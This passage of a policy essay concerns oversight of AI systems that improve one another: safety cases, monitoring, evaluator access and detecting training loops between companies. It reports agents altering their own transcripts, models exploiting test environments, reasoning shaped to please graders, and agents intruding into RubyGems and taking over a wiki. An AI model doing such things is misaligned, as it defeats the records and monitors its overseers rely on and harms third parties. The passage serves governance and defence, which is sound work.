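OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of OpenAI's more concrete initial guidelines, including manual checks of training data, penalties for models that exploit their test environment, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

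Two of OpenAI's guidelines matter especially when monitoring several systems. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter later. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered entries in their transcripts, so ordinary logs are a weak record of which agent influenced which. OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would learn less from it. The same problem would arise in a population whose agents grade each other's reasoning.

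The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to coding agents that rewrite their harnesses and share skills without training, as in Group-Evolving Agents.

A safety case for one member of a population also depends on assumptions about the others. If the case for system A relies on system B refusing 95% of harmful requests, and B's next version refuses 85%, someone has to review A's case even though A hasn't changed. The developer could avoid rewriting every case in every round by stating in advance how far B may move from its baseline before A's approval lapses.

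By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. Live monitoring could also leave little time for training if every alert paused a run. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,100 alerts a day, of which only 99 would be real.

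A developer can reduce the burden by matching the strictness of the checks to the type of change. Gong and colleagues would require the strongest checks for changes to shared components, judges and the improvement procedure itself, and lighter ones for local changes. A new note in one agent's private memory might need only an automatic test, while a new acceptance test for the whole population would need human approval.

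*Iron Makes Iron* also objects to slowing down at all. It warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security. But it supports laws to keep people in actual control of AI development, and that control requires monitoring. The disagreement is about which processes need close supervision.

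In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configuration would suit joint improvement better than one based on a single model's abilities, because a population can become more dangerous without any member becoming more capable.

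Gong and colleagues describe three features that could help define such a threshold: how long changes last, what the systems can change, and how much of the process runs without people. Agents that share notes for an afternoon and then delete them would fall below the threshold for how long changes last. Agents that rewrite one another's acceptance tests overnight would be above the threshold on all three features if the changes persisted.

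### Evaluators inside companies

Most of these checks require access that only the developer has. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests indicators for governments to track. CSET finds that evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Some recent laws require AI companies to be more open, but they don't focus on these indicators.

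Laws may also miss joint improvement that happens inside a company, since research agents that improve one another may never be released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under Californian and European rules, covers models that OpenAI has released but covers models it uses internally only in some cases.

Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this arrangement is separate from METR's study, but the study illustrates the value of embedding evaluators. He argued that reviewers can spot problems better when they have more access. For a population of systems, evaluators would need access to the lineage records and saved early versions, because they couldn't measure drift from the latest models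 alone.

Giving an evaluator access doesn't guarantee that anyone else learns what it finds. Infobae notes that because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research. A company could withdraw that access and free use.

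Disclosing what makes training faster could help a company's rivals, but disclosing whether any system's refusal rate has fallen more than three standard errors below its original level would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models. If the company and the evaluator agreed on such questions beforehand, the evaluator could publish the answers without negotiating each one.

### When the process crosses company boundaries

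Suppose company X trains a coding agent on public code, some of which company Y's agent wrote. Y later trains its agent on code from X's agent. The two agents are now improving each other, but both companies' lineage records list the data only as "public code". An evaluator inside either company would have no reason to look for a loop.

The pace of change can be just as hard to see. In the earlier example of two laboratories that learn from each other, an evaluator who measured the effect inside only one of them would conclude that the feedback was fading. The evaluator would need figures from both to find that it could sustain itself.

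Website operators see some of the traffic between systems, and they have already discovered misbehaviour that the developer hadn't made public. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had revealed them, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over an abandoned German wiki in the spring, but chose not to disclose it. It later said that this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. But each operator sees only its own site and can't tell whether a model was later trained on what agents left there.

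Governments are better placed to combine records from several companies. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and have it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. Even with that funding, CAISI would need both companies' lineage records to detect a loop between X and Y.

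The companies might agree to share something less sensitive, such as short digital fingerprints of the texts their systems produced and the texts they trained on. Each company could send these to a trusted third party. A match between one system's output and another's training data would reveal a link without exposing the texts. But rewriting a text changes its fingerprint, and hidden traits can survive paraphrasing, so this method would miss some of the links that matter most. It would also cover only the companies that took part.
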